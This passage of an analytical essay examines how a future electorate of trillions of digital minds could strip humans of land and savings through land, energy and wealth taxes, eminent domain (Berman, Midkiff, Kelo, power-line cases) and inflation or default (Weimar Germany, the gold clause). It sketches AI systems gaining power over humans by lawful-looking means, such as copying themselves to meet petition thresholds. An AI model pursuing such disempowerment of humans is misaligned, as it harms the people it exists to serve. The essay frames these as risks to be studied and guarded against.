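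George's followers also make a moral argument. In *Land Ownership Makes No Sense*, Jehan and Bram (2023) compare a landlord to someone who fences off a desert oasis and sells its water to local people for as much as they can afford. They think the landlord is renting people's own rights back to them, because everyone needs land and nobody can make more of it. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth was "the common property of the human race", and that landowners therefore owed the community a rent.

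A digital mind could accept all of this and ask why Paine included only humans. It would come into existence on a planet where every acre already had an owner. Humans would look to it much like the landowner near Oakland, since most owners would have inherited their land or bought it before the digital economy made it valuable.

Humans could answer that many of them paid for their land with wages the government had already taxed. George opposed compensating landowners because he thought they had no right to the rent, much as the American Anti-Slavery Society opposed compensating planters for freeing their slaves. But the oasis argument gives humans a claim to some land, since they need it for shelter and food. If digital legislators sincerely believed the argument, they would leave each human an untaxed plot large enough to live on.

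George's promise to abolish other taxes would help humans very little. If digital minds did almost all the work, replacing taxes on wages with a tax on land would move the tax burden from digital workers to human landowners. An equal dividend from the revenue wouldn't make up for this, because humans would share it with trillions of digital minds.

### A small share of wealth and a large share of land

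Humans start out owning all private land. A digital economy can build more chips, robots and power stations but not more of Earth's surface, so digital minds can get this land only if humans sell or lose it. Assadi told Filan that he expects AIs to own most property eventually because they'll earn more than humans and invest their earnings. Most of that investment would probably go into things that factories can make more of.

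In the earlier example of dilution, humans end up with 1,000 units of wealth and digital minds with 99,000. Suppose that the humans' 1% of total wealth includes all the land, worth 500 units. A 95% land tax at 5% interest would cut the land's value to 25 units, so humans would lose nearly half of their wealth. The digital majority would increase their wealth by less than 0.5%, but they would probably lose even less from the precedent set by the tax.

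Digital minds might not want much of Earth's land, since they could run on servers at sea or in space. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a future in which AIs respect human property and both groups accumulate capital, though dilution shrinks the human share toward zero. They warn that the two economies could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals on a finite planet, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space.

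### Energy and matter

A tax on energy would fall on humans even if they owned no land. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a human needs as much energy as 120 digital minds. Suppose a tax costs each digital mind $10 a year and each human $1,200, and nobody uses less energy because of it. With 8 trillion digital minds and 8 billion humans, the tax raises $89.6 trillion. If the government pays this out equally, everyone receives $11.19. Each digital mind gains $1.19, and each human loses about $1,189.

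No one would have to dislike humans to vote for that. Governments have already paid citizens equal dividends from taxes on carbon emissions, and supporters could describe this tax as a reward for using little energy. Growiec and colleagues list taxes on energy, chips, robots and AI use among the proposals for sharing the gains from AI with people. Humans may well pass some of these taxes while they have the votes, and a digital legislature could then raise the rates and spend the money on itself.

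A tax on matter would be harsher. If the rate were $10 a kilogram, a 70-kilogram human would owe $700 a year for his own body, while a digital mind whose share of a server weighed 20 grams would owe 20 cents. A human couldn't avoid the tax by selling, as a landowner could, because he needs the carbon in his body to live. In practice this would be a poll tax, a fixed charge for being alive. That would make it easy to recognize as an attack on humans, so it might alarm other minds in a way that a land tax wouldn't. It would also be an odd way to raise money, since human bodies contain very little of Earth's carbon.

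### Wealth taxes

A wealth tax each year takes a fraction of everything a person owns, and its effect depends on how that fraction compares with the return. If property earns 5% a year, a 2% wealth tax takes 40% of the income, and a 5% tax takes all of it. The table shows the wealth over time of a human who starts with $1 million, earns 5% a year and spends $30,000 a year.

| Wealth tax | Share of the income it takes | The human's $1 million |
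|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | Grows to about $1.56m in 30 years |
| 2% | 40% | Stays at $1m |
| 5% | 100% | Runs out in about 33 years |
| 8% | 160% | Runs out in about 23 years |

A digital mind with the same $1 million as a human and running costs of $25 a year could pay a tax of almost 5% forever. A law that taxed both at that rate would treat them equally, but it would use up the human's fortune because he also has to pay for food.

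How a tax compares with returns also depends on how often it is collected. If wealth doubled every month, as Hanson thinks it might in a robot economy, a yearly tax of 5% would hardly matter. But the legislature could tax wealth monthly instead, and a monthly rate of 50% would cancel the growth.

Growiec and colleagues study how such taxes would affect inequality among humans if AIs stayed aligned with human goals. They predict that once AI can do every essential task, AI software's share of income will shrink toward zero along with labour's, so a tax on AI services would eventually raise little. A government that wanted substantial revenue would therefore have to tax chips and robots, whoever owned them. They see this as good for humans without capital, but under a digital majority it would harm humans who had bought shares in data centers to support themselves.

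They also show that taxing capital income at nearly 100% and sharing the proceeds equally gives everyone the same income as dividing the capital itself would, leaving the old owners with the title but almost no income from it. They expect these owners to evade the tax, move capital abroad or lie about its value. Humans could try the same with their shares, but they would need somewhere to move them, and land can't be moved.

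A ruler usually has some interest in keeping taxpayers alive. Assadi told Filan that the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But those farmers grew a new crop every year. Human landlords would produce nothing, so a ruler would lose no output by killing them.

### British estate duty

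Britain taxed large inheritances for eighty years while its great landowners declined. In the 1870s, estates of more than 1,000 acres covered over half of England. In 1894, Parliament introduced estate duty, a tax on whatever a person left at death. Because a family paid it about once a generation, its burden is easier to judge as the yearly wealth tax that would take the same amount over 30 years.

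| Year | Top rate of estate duty | Equivalent yearly wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1914 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1919 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1930 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1949 | 80% | 5.2% |

If farmland earned about 3% a year, a family could pay the early rates out of rent. The 1919 rate took more than half of the rent, and the 1949 rate took more than all of it. But from 1949 Parliament cut the rate on agricultural land by 45%, which brought the top rate down to 44%, or about 1.9% of the land's value a year.

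The greatest wave of land sales came too early for estate duty to be the main cause. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though the historians Beckett and Turner later argued that this was too high. Farmers who owned the land they worked held about 11% of England and Wales in 1914 and 36% in 1927. Parliament didn't raise the top rate of estate duty to 40% until 1919, so few of the sellers could have inherited land taxed at that rate.

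Landowners had other reasons to sell. Cheap American grain had cut the price of wheat from about 57 shillings a quarter in the early 1870s to 23 in 1894, and rents fell with it. The Settled Land Act of 1882 made it easier for heirs to sell estates that their families had tied up for generations. During the First World War, income tax rose steeply and the government limited farm rents. By 1919 a landowner could increase his income by selling to his tenants and buying government bonds. Estate duty, and the fear of higher rates, probably explain a minority of these sales and a larger part of the losses after 1945.

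The Cavendish family's case shows how heavy the later duty could be. The tenth Duke of Devonshire gave most of his property to his son, which would have avoided the tax if he had lived for five years after the gift. He died a few months short of that, in 1950, and the family owed about £7 million. They sold land and gave up Hardwick Hall and several important works of art, but kept Chatsworth, their main house.

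*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, attributes the decline of the aristocracy mainly to industry. Most growth came from new factories and railways, many of which paid for their expansion from their own profits, so landowners could not buy a share of everything. Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich. Another reader replied that this counts only the few families who kept their titles and money. He pointed out that if even 0.1% of Britons still lived on land rents, there would be about 68,000 of them, and he doubted that most of today's 1,500 or so titled nobles do.

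British landowners, like the slaveholders' sons, could recover through work or marriage, but these would rarely help humans under a digital majority. A digital majority could also pass an estate duty very easily, because minds that never died would never owe it. Humans would pay almost all of the tax, even though the law applied to everyone.

### When a tax becomes a taking

An owner can lose an entire property over a small tax debt if the law lets the government keep what the sale raises above the debt. Geraldine Tyler moved out of her Minneapolis condominium in 2010, and the property tax on it went unpaid. By 2015 she owed about $2,300 in tax and $13,000 in interest and penalties. Hennepin County took the condominium, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money, about $25,000 more than she owed. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that she could sue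 for the extra money, because a government that keeps more than the debt takes property without compensation.

That ruling would protect humans from a predatory collector but not from a high tax. In the example of the 95% tax, an owner who missed one year's payment would owe $950,000 on land worth $1 million. The county would have to give him the remaining $50,000, less interest and penalties, which the legislature also sets. Minnesota gave owners three years to pay before they lost their homes. If a digital legislature counted those years in the subjective time of minds running at 1,000 times human speed, a human would have about 26 hours to pay.

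American courts have almost never struck down a tax merely because the rate was too high. Germany's constitutional court came closer in 1995, when it said that a wealth tax and the other taxes on a property's income should together take no more than about half of that income. At a 5% return, a wealth tax above 2.5% would break that limit by itself. But in 2006 the court said that the constitution sets no general limit at one half.

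A high land tax can cost an owner as much as a seizure. At 5% interest, a 95% annual tax on land value costs him as much as if the state took 19 of every 20 acres and left the rest untaxed. A 5% tax is equivalent to losing half his acres, and a 1% tax to losing one in six. In the United States, the government would have to pay for land it seized but would owe nothing for taxing it, so a digital majority bound by the Constitution would have a reason to prefer the tax.

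A fairer test would compare what current owners lose when a tax passes with what they get back in public services, dividends and cuts to other taxes. A 1% land tax that pays for courts and police is ordinary taxation, even if some humans have to move. A 95% tax that pays for dividends to 8 trillion digital minds is expropriation, since humans would lose nearly all the value of their land and get back about 0.1% of the money. At rates in between, which are harder to judge, a digital legislature could take much of the value of human land while sincerely believing it was only collecting taxes.

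## Eminent domain: from Hawaiian land reform to data-center power lines

A high land tax can push owners into selling, but a government that wants a particular field can't rely on it. It can instead use eminent domain, the power to buy property from someone who doesn't want to sell, which most countries have in some form. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment restricts this power in one clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." An owner can therefore argue that the use isn't public or that the price isn't just. The clause has not changed since 1791, but the Supreme Court has given up almost all control over which uses count as public.

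### From public use to public purpose

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berman v. Parker* (1954) concerned a department store in Southwest Washington, D.C. Congress had created an agency to clear slums, and around the store 64% of homes were beyond repair and 58% had outside toilets. Almost all of the area's 5,012 residents were Black. The agency planned to buy the whole area, rebuild it and let private developers have part of the land. The store's owners objected that their building was not a slum, and that the government was taking it from one businessman to give to another.

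Justice William Douglas, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected both objections. Congress could decide that the capital should be beautiful as well as sanitary, and it could plan for a whole area instead of judging each building. Douglas called the courts' role in deciding whether a purpose was public "an extremely narrow one". Once the owners received just compensation, they had no further rights to assert.

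### Hawaii's land reform

In the mid-1960s, Hawaii's legislature found that the state and federal governments owned almost 49% of the land and that 72 private owners held another 47%. Thousands of families owned their houses but leased the land underneath. The big landowners said they leased land because selling it would bring large federal tax bills. A forced sale would be taxed less, so the legislature decided to force the sales.

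Under the Land Reform Act of 1967, tenants on a tract of at least five acres could ask the Hawaii Housing Authority to condemn the land, that is, take it by eminent domain. The request needed 25 tenants, or tenants on half the lots if that was fewer. The authority held a hearing on whether the purchase would serve the Act's purposes. If the landowner and the tenants couldn't agree on a price, a court set it at the market value of the landowner's interest. The authority then sold the lots to the tenants, at most one each. It could lend them up to 90% of the price, but in practice the tenants supplied all the money.

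Frank Midkiff and his fellow trustees of the Bishop Estate, the largest private landowner on Oahu, sued in 1979. A federal trial judge upheld the Act, but the appeals court struck it down as "a naked attempt" to take A's property and give it to B for B's private benefit.

In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a state may use eminent domain for any purpose within its general power to legislate for public welfare. Breaking up a land monopoly was a familiar use of that power, and several American states had done something similar to large proprietors after the Revolution. The government did not have to occupy the land, so it could pass it directly to private buyers. The Court also held that the Act did not have to succeed, as long as the legislature "rationally could have believed"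 that it would.

O'Connor kept one limit, under which a taking solely to benefit a particular private person would be void even if the state paid for it. The justices did not consider whether Hawaii's prices were fair, because nobody had appealed that point.

### What the reform changed

Landowners had sold 23,754 house lots to tenants by September 1991, according to the Hawaii Office of the Auditor's *The Resale of Leasehold Properties Converted to Fee Simple Ownership* (fee simple means full ownership). All but 295 were on Oahu. Houses on leased land fell from about half of the island's single-family home resales in the late 1970s to less than a tenth after 1990.

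Tenants seem to have paid roughly what the land was worth. A house on leased land typically sold for 70 to 90% of the price of a similar house with its land, and the landowner's interest sold for another 15 to 30%. In nearly every neighbourhood, the two prices added up to within about 10% of the full price, so there was little profit in buying both interests separately and reselling them together. But estates that sold around 1980 missed the steep rise in Oahu land prices between 1987 and 1991.

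The reform had no visible effect on house prices. In *Act 307* (1967), the Hawaii State Legislature had blamed inflated land prices on the shortage of lots that families could own outright. The Act changed who owned existing lots but created no new ones, and prices in the converted neighbourhoods followed the rest of the Oahu market. Hawaii now has the highest housing costs in the country.

Saxer (2025) draws on the work of law professor Ezra Rosser to argue, in *The Truth About Midkiff Justifies Kelo's Reversal*, that the Court also misjudged whose land the state was taking. The Bishop Estate, which sold 57% of the lots, was a trust for educating Native Hawaiian children. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop had left it her land when she died in 1884, with instructions not to sell unless necessary. The federal and state governments together held just over half of Oahu, but the Act applied to leased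 house lots, so it did not affect their empty land. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs told the Court that the tenants in the case were affluent people in Honolulu's best neighbourhoods.

The Act set a general rule about leased land and did not mention Native Hawaiians, but more than half of the burden fell on a trust for their children.

### *Kelo* and the state laws that followed

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a city could take ordinary homes, not just slums or large estates, for economic development. New London, Connecticut, wanted to replace a modest neighbourhood with a development meant to bring jobs and tax revenue, but Susette Kelo and several neighbours refused to sell. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that governments had long promoted economic development, and that no principle distinguished it from the public purposes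 the Court had already accepted. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, added that courts should still forbid takings meant to favour particular private parties under a pretext of public benefit.

In her dissent, reprinted in JURIST's *Eminent domain ruling* (2005), O'Connor argued that the ruling in effect deletes the words "for public use" from the Constitution, because almost any property could produce more for the public in someone else's hands. *Supreme Court rules in property rights dispute* (2005) quotes her warning that a state could now replace "any farm with a factory". Justice Clarence Thomas warned in a separate dissent that the losses would fall mostly on poor communities, which are less likely to put land to its most profitable use and have little political power to resist. Under a digital majority, even rich biological humans would have both disadvantages.

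O'Connor defended her opinion in *Midkiff* by saying that Hawaii had removed a harm, whereas New London only wanted a benefit. Saxer thinks this distinction fails. Hawaii's tenants got the benefit of owning their land, and New London could have said it was curing unemployment. A digital legislature could similarly say that human owners were harming everyone else by keeping houses on land needed for servers.

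The ruling was so unpopular that more than forty states passed laws in response. Florida banned takings for economic development and for slum clearance. Michigan voters required the state to pay at least 125% of market value for a person's main home, and Indiana set 150% for owner-occupied homes in many transfers to private parties. Many other states kept an exception for "blighted" property and defined blight so loosely that their bans changed little. The new laws mostly did not affect takings for power lines, which legislatures and courts had long treated as a public use.

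New London's developers never built the planned project on Kelo's land, which stood empty for more than a decade. In March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to take up a request to overturn *Kelo*.

### What a fair price leaves out

American courts usually define just compensation as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. That measure ignores what the property is worth to its owner. Homeowners who choose not to sell at the market price usually value their homes at more than that. If a family wouldn't sell for less than $900,000 and the house would fetch $700,000, the state pays $700,000 and the family loses the other $200,000 in value. Under Michigan's rule, the state would pay $875,000, which covers most of the gap.

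Courts also exclude from compensation any rise in value that comes from the project itself. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court applied this rule to land that the government needed for a railway line because a new dam in California would flood the old one. Suppose a planned data center raises the value of a farmer's 100 acres from $10,000 to $500,000 an acre. If the land is taken for the project, he gets $1 million for land now worth $50 million, and can buy only two acres nearby at the new price.

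A good argument for the rule is that the farmer did nothing to make his land more valuable, and without the rule the public would pay more for the land because of its own spending. Henry George would have agreed. But the farmer's neighbour, whose land lies just outside the project, keeps the whole increase. And when a private company owns the project, the farmer could have bargained for a share of the gain if the company had needed his consent.

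How much the rule costs owners depends on what counts as the project. Owners still benefit from a general rise in land prices, and in *Miller* the Court treated land that was probably part of the project from the start differently from land that the government decided to take later. *Berman* lets a legislature plan for a large area. A digital legislature could therefore announce a single plan to convert an entire state to data centers and power stations, and then argue that the plan caused all later increases in land prices. A human whose land the state took 20 years afterwards might be paid its price in the year of the announcement.

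A legislature could also push the market price down before buying. In the last section's example, a 95% land tax cut the price of a plot from $20 million to $1 million. The state could pass the tax, buy the plot for $1 million and then repeal the tax. Courts often disregard a fall in value caused by the project the land is being taken for, but a general land tax would apply to everyone, so an owner would have trouble proving that its purpose was to make his land cheaper.

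### Power lines for data centers

Data-center companies mostly buy their sites from willing sellers, so much of the current conflict over eminent domain is about the power lines that supply those sites. Utilities usually want easements, which are permanent rights to use a strip of land that the owner still owns.

Grant County, in Washington State, is spending $260 million to roughly double the electricity it can send to the town of Quincy, which has dozens of data-center buildings. Kim's *WA utility can take land for data center power lines* reports that the most disputed stretch crosses 112 parcels, including 34 homes. The county's public utility considered two routes that would have affected fewer than ten homes, but rejected them because the permits would take longer. It said finishing sooner could bring in hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a month.

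Nine owners went to court, arguing that the utility had not followed the state's rules on negotiation and appraisal. In August 2026 the judge ruled that the utility could take the land even if it had not followed those rules, and left the price to a later trial. The owners have appealed.

The utility's appraiser valued Jacque Rasmussen's property at $191,000, and the appraiser she hired put it almost $600,000 higher. For an easement, the utility generally offers 25% of the land's value beside a road and 40% across open country. It offered Felicitas Quintero's family $2,415 for an easement on a third of an acre of their front lawn, which they will still own but with a transmission line across it. At those rates, the offer implies a land value of about $18,000 to $29,000 an acre.

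The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is much larger. The regional grid operator chose the energy company PSEG to build the power line, which would run 67 miles in a strip 150 feet wide, or about 1,200 acres. It would require clearing 479 acres of forest, according to WYPR's *New application deadline sought for Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* (2026). PSEG says Maryland could face blackouts without the line. Opponents call it an extension cable for Northern Virginia's data centers.

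Maryland law lets anyone "having the power of eminent domain" survey private land. A company normally gets that power when the state's Public Service Commission approves its line, but the commission can't approve PSEG's line until the company has surveyed the route. Hundreds of owners refused to let surveyors in, and PSEG sued about 300 of them. In June 2025 Judge Adam Abelson ruled that PSEG already qualified and gave it access to 117 properties, as WMAR's *Maryland landowners lose fight to block power line surveys on their properties* reported. An appeals court upheld the order in August 2026, finding that PSEG "likely" had the power because it would be unworkable to make the company wait for an approval that depended on the surveys.

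Some owners kept resisting, and Abelson sent federal marshals to accompany surveyors on a few properties. In July 2026 he held Andrea Kable, a horse farm owner, in contempt for repeatedly obstructing them. She had written on TikTok, "YOU WILL HAVE TO KILL ME." He ordered her to pay $2,000 of PSEG's legal fees, according to The Daily Record's *Try me again* (2026). The company had asked for $35,000 and said it had spent $102,400 on its complaint against her.

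In November 2026, 60 owners asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their lawyers argue that a court may protect a right PSEG already has but may not create one by predicting that the company will get it, Condon reports in *Landowners petition U.S. Supreme Court in Piedmont power line case*. PSEG has not taken any land under these orders, which allow only temporary surveys, and owners can claim compensation for damage. The state commission won't decide on the line itself before 2027.

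In both disputes, the owners, the judges, the utility managers and most of the customers are human. Under a digital majority, the judges would probably depend on the electricity themselves, much as human judges depend on water and roads.

### The same doctrines under digital judges

Suppose 8 billion humans own all the private land, and 8 trillion digital minds rent space on it for their servers. Humans would be 0.1% of the population, and a legislature could call them a land oligopoly. It could find that concentrated ownership raised everyone's rent, and under *Midkiff* the courts would ask only whether the legislature could rationally have believed that.

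The legislature could copy Hawaii's procedure almost word for word. Hawaii required applications from as few as 25 tenants, and a digital tenant could supply the other 24 by copying itself. The limit of one lot per buyer would not stop a mind that could make a million copies of itself, because each copy could buy a lot.

Human owners could appeal to Kennedy's rule against favouring particular private parties, but trillions of tenants are too broad a group to count as one. The public benefit would also be real if a data center paid more tax than the houses it replaced. Owners could claim discrimination instead, but they would have to prove the legislature's motive, which is hard when the stated use is respectable. In 1924 Manhattan Beach, California, condemned a seaside resort that Willa and Charles Bruce ran for Black visitors, saying it would build a park, which is plainly a public use.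 Saxer writes that the city left the land vacant for 30 years and that the couple's heirs recovered it only in 2022.

A stricter test for takings might help. When the Court was considering *Kelo*, the law professors David Callies and Nicole Garnett and eleven colleagues proposed that governments should have to show a real link between a taking and its purpose, and a specific need for each parcel. Saxer thinks Hawaii's Act would have failed this test, since it took lots in bulk and added no housing. Human judges could adopt the test now, but a later Court could drop it with five votes, the number that decided *Kelo*, whereas amending the Constitution requires 38 states.

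Digital judges could also reinterpret "just compensation", for example by deciding that the just price of land is what its human owner originally paid for it. The Constitution doesn't mention market value; courts chose that measure. Judges have weakened owners' claims under other texts, as when they let Congress cancel promises to pay bondholders in gold, and South Africa's Expropriation Act already allows nil compensation for some unused land.

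### What full payment would protect

If the state paid the full current value, a human would lose his home or farm but keep his wealth. The Bishop Estate, now Kamehameha Schools, may have gained from selling. Saxer reports a claim that it is worth much more today because it could invest the proceeds at higher returns, though the effect of the reform is still disputed. A human with cash could likewise buy shares in the digital economy, and they might gain value faster than his land would have.

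Full payment would also remove most of the majority's reason to take property. In the earlier model, humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and taking it reduces the value of all property by a fraction *d*. If the state pays owners a fraction *p* of the value of what it takes, the majority gains only when *d* is smaller than *s*(1 − *p*). The table shows this limit on *d* when humans own 10% of all wealth.

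| Share of the value that the state pays | Taking pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the majority pays full price, it gains nothing, so even a slight fall in the value of other property makes the taking a loss. But payment also makes other owners less afraid, so *d* would probably fall too. American governments take land for roads every year without frightening investors. A majority that paid 90% of the price might alarm almost nobody, and it could keep the other 10%.

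Paying 2% of the land's new value, as in the farmer's case, protects humans hardly better than paying nothing. Paying for the rise in value would protect them much better, and the state could pay in shares of the project instead of dollars. If the farmer received a tenth of his land's new value in shares, he would have $5 million instead of $1 million, and his holding would grow with the data center.

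Even full payment can't replace a place to live if the state is buying out a whole region. The Quinteros wanted enough money to give their children somewhere else to play outside, and a fair award could pay for that in a county with plenty of open land. A human who had to leave a town that was becoming a data center would need to find another town that wasn't about to become one too. If he took the award in cash, he would also have to spend or invest it before rising prices reduced its value.

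## Inflation and default: the German inflation and the American gold clause

If the state buys a farm for $1 million and the farmer puts the money in a bank, he has swapped land for a nominal claim, a promise to pay a fixed number of currency units. Bonds and fixed pensions are also nominal claims. If prices double, the farmer still has $1 million, but it buys half as much.

Retired humans would probably hold a lot of these claims, because bonds and pensions provide a predictable income for food and rent, whereas share prices can halve in a year. Humans who sold land because of a tax or a compulsory purchase would also receive money. Digital minds could take more risk because they would have wages, and they would invest their savings in the chips and power stations that raise their earnings. Many would borrow to buy these, partly from humans through banks and pension funds. Inflation would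 then move wealth from human lenders to digital borrowers, and the largest borrower might be a government that digital voters elect.

### Germany, 1914 to 1923

The German government paid for the First World War largely by borrowing. After the war it owed reparations to the victors, and no cabinet was willing to raise taxes or cut spending enough to pay them. Instead, the government sold its debt to the Reichsbank, the central bank, which paid with newly created money. As the government spent that money, prices rose, and the marks owed to lenders bought less.

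German prices rose about 2.45-fold during the First World War and another 30-fold between the armistice and June 1922, according to *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2024). After that they rose by more than 50% a month. By November 1923 a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, up from 4.2 marks before the war.

Suppose a widow owned 100,000 marks of government bonds in 1914. By June 1922 they were worth only about 1,400 prewar marks, so she had lost almost 99% of her savings before the hyperinflation began. By November 1923 her bonds were worth a ten-millionth of a prewar mark, and the government's entire war debt of 154 billion marks was worth about 15 prewar pfennigs.

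Few lenders expected this. German inflation had averaged 0.7% a year from 1871 until the war, and prices stopped rising for much of 1920. Investors bought long-term company bonds at fixed interest rates in 1919 and 1920. Until June 1922, contracts to buy foreign currency a month ahead showed no sign that traders expected a large fall in the mark. Foreigners bought marks hoping the currency would recover, and Keynes lost £20,000 by betting against it too early. Some borrowers even hurried to repay their loans in 1922 because they thought the mark was about to rise.

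Companies with large debts gained the most. Brunnermeier and colleagues collected the accounts of about 700 German companies and ranked them by how much they owed in 1917, before anyone could have planned for the inflation. On average, debts equalled 43% of a company's assets, and inflation had wiped out nearly all of that debt by 1922. Companies that had owed more went on to pay less interest and hire more workers. A company whose debt ratio was one standard deviation higher employed about 7.5% more people during the inflation. Bankruptcies fell sharply and stayed low even in 1923, when output collapsed.

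The country as a whole also did well at first. Output per person rose by 20% between 1919 and 1922, while output in other industrial countries fell. For those three years, most Germans had little reason to stop the inflation, even though it was ruining their creditors. We can't tell from the comparison between companies how much of the boom the inflation caused, and by late 1923 unemployment had reached nearly 30%.

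### What the revaluation gave back

For most of the inflation, German courts treated all marks as equal, so a borrower could pay off a prewar mortgage in paper money. In November 1923, when a loaf of bread cost about 200 billion marks, the country's highest civil court ruled that this violated the duty of good faith. The government didn't want judges to restore old debts in full, so in February 1924 it limited the revaluation of mortgages to 15% of their original gold value. TIME's *Germany* reported that the government also suspended payments on its own debt "at least, until all reparation payments have been made".

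In 1925 the German government offered to pay 5% on $17.5 billion of old public loans. According to TIME, it accepted a moral but not a legal responsibility to the bondholders. The laws the Reichstag passed that July did not treat all creditors the same.

| Prewar claim of 1,000 marks | Amount restored | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 250 marks | The borrower could wait until 1932 to repay |
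| Company bond | 150 marks | Holders since before July 1920 got a further claim of up to 100 marks |
| Government bond held since before July 1920 | 125 marks | The state chose by lottery whom to repay each year, over 30 years |
| Government bond bought later | 25 marks | No interest until Germany had finished paying reparations |

The widow would have got back 12,500 marks if she had kept her bonds, possibly not until the 1950s, but nothing if she had sold them in 1921 to pay her rent. Creditors also had to know the rules. In August 1925 the government told companies to invite people who had held their bonds since before July 1920 to apply for revaluation at once, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

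The cut-off date was meant to favour the original savers over speculators who had bought bonds cheaply during the inflation. Inflation reduces every claim in a currency by the same proportion, but a government that defaults can choose whom to pay, as Germany did by setting this date. A digital legislature could pay in full on bonds bought in the last ten years and pay only 2.5% of what it owed on those bought earlier. If humans had bought their bonds before the digital economy took off and digital minds had bought theirs afterwards, the law would impose the loss on humans without mentioning them.

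German creditors could vote, and they formed associations and small parties to demand more repayment. *Inflation, Revaluation, and the Crisis of Middle-Class Politics* traces the break-up of Germany's party system to these years, well before the Depression or the Nazis' electoral breakthrough. Yet these millions of angry voters recovered only a quarter of their mortgages and an eighth or less of their government bonds. Human creditors who made up 0.1% of a mostly digital electorate could expect to recover less.

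### The American gold clause

For decades, American lenders had protected themselves against inflation by writing gold clauses into their contracts. These clauses obliged the borrower to repay in gold coin of a fixed weight, or its value in other money. The US government made the same promise in the bonds it sold in 1918 to pay for the war, which were payable "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value".

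In April 1933, during the Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to exchange their gold coins for paper dollars at face value. On 5 June, Congress voided gold clauses in all contracts, past and future, and let borrowers repay "dollar for dollar" in any legal money. In January 1934 Roosevelt cut the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains of standard gold to just over 15. The price of gold rose from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, so a dollar was worth 41% less in gold.

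John Perry owned a $10,000 bond from 1918. When the Treasury redeemed it in 1934, he asked for $16,931.25, the new price of the gold he had been promised. The Treasury offered $10,000, and he sued.

In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Perry in principle but awarded him no money. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress could void gold clauses in private contracts but couldn't break the government's own promises, because then a pledge of national credit would be "a vain promise". He relied partly on section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which had reassured people who lent to the Union in the Civil War. But Perry could recover only what he had actually lost. Since nobody could legally export gold or trade it freely at home, the promised coins would have been worth no more to him than ordinary dollars. Hughes concluded that paying him $16,931.25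 would be "an unjustified enrichment".

The state had first used the law to make the promised gold worth less to its owner, and the Court then measured his loss by that lower value. The legislature in the last section did the same thing when it taxed land heavily before buying it. Justice James McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters that default "is thus made both easy and safe". Justice Harlan Stone, who voted with the majority on the result, agreed that the government had made itself "immune from liability". Later in 1935 Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits over the clause.

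Hughes had a reasonable argument about fairness. According to a 1935 news report in Papers Past, Hughes said that Perry had received dollars with more purchasing power than the ones he lent. Consumer prices were about 11% lower in 1934 than in 1918, so Perry could buy more with his $10,000 than when he bought the bond. The government had about $21 billion of gold-clause debt in May 1933, and paying it in full would have cost 69% more, an extra $14.5 billion, or a quarter of that year's GDP. Taxpayers would have paid that during a depression to bondholders whose money had already gained value.

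But Perry had bought protection against this, and he received $6,931 less than the contract promised, so he was expropriated even though falling prices had made him better off.

Voiding the gold clauses seems to have done little harm to the government's credit. By February 1935 it had sold about $16.5 billion of new debt without gold clauses, and its long-term interest rates fell during those years. Investors in the Depression had few better places to put their money, so a government that did the same in a boom might harm its credit more.

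### Taking without an order

To take a farm by eminent domain, the state has to identify the farm, notify the owner and pay a price that a court can review. It can inflate away a deposit without doing any of this. The central bank buys government debt with new money, the government spends the money, and prices rise. The depositor's balance doesn't change and the bank will pay every dollar it owes him, so he has nobody to sue for breach of contract.

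He probably couldn't claim compensation from the government either. In the *Legal Tender Cases* (1871), which upheld the paper money of the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects owners against direct appropriation of their property, but not against indirect losses from a lawful use of government power. A digital majority that respected the Constitution as human judges have read it could therefore take much of the value of human savings without buying or seizing anything, or even identifying the human savers.

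Congress had to pass a law to void gold clauses because lenders had written this defence against devaluation into their contracts. Most modern savers have no such defence. Congress has allowed gold clauses in new contracts since 1977, but few people use them.

### Who would lose in the United States

In *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth*, Doepke and Schneider (2006) estimated what a moderate inflation would do. They combined national accounts of who owes money to whom with a survey of household finances. For each group, they subtracted dollar debts, including those people owe indirectly as shareholders, from dollar assets. They then assumed that inflation ran five percentage points higher than expected for ten years, roughly as it did in the 1970s.

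The losses depend on how quickly lenders adjust. If every year's inflation surprises them, every dollar claim loses 39% of its value. If they recognize the whole ten-year path at once, a lender loses only until his loan falls due and he can lend again at a higher rate, so a payment due in five years loses about 20%. These cases set the upper and lower limits. The table shows the losses in 1989 for American households over 75, as a share of their net worth.

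| Households over 75 | Markets adjust at once | Every year is a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (lowest fifth by income) | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Middle class | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Rich (top tenth by wealth) | 4.7% | 10.8% |

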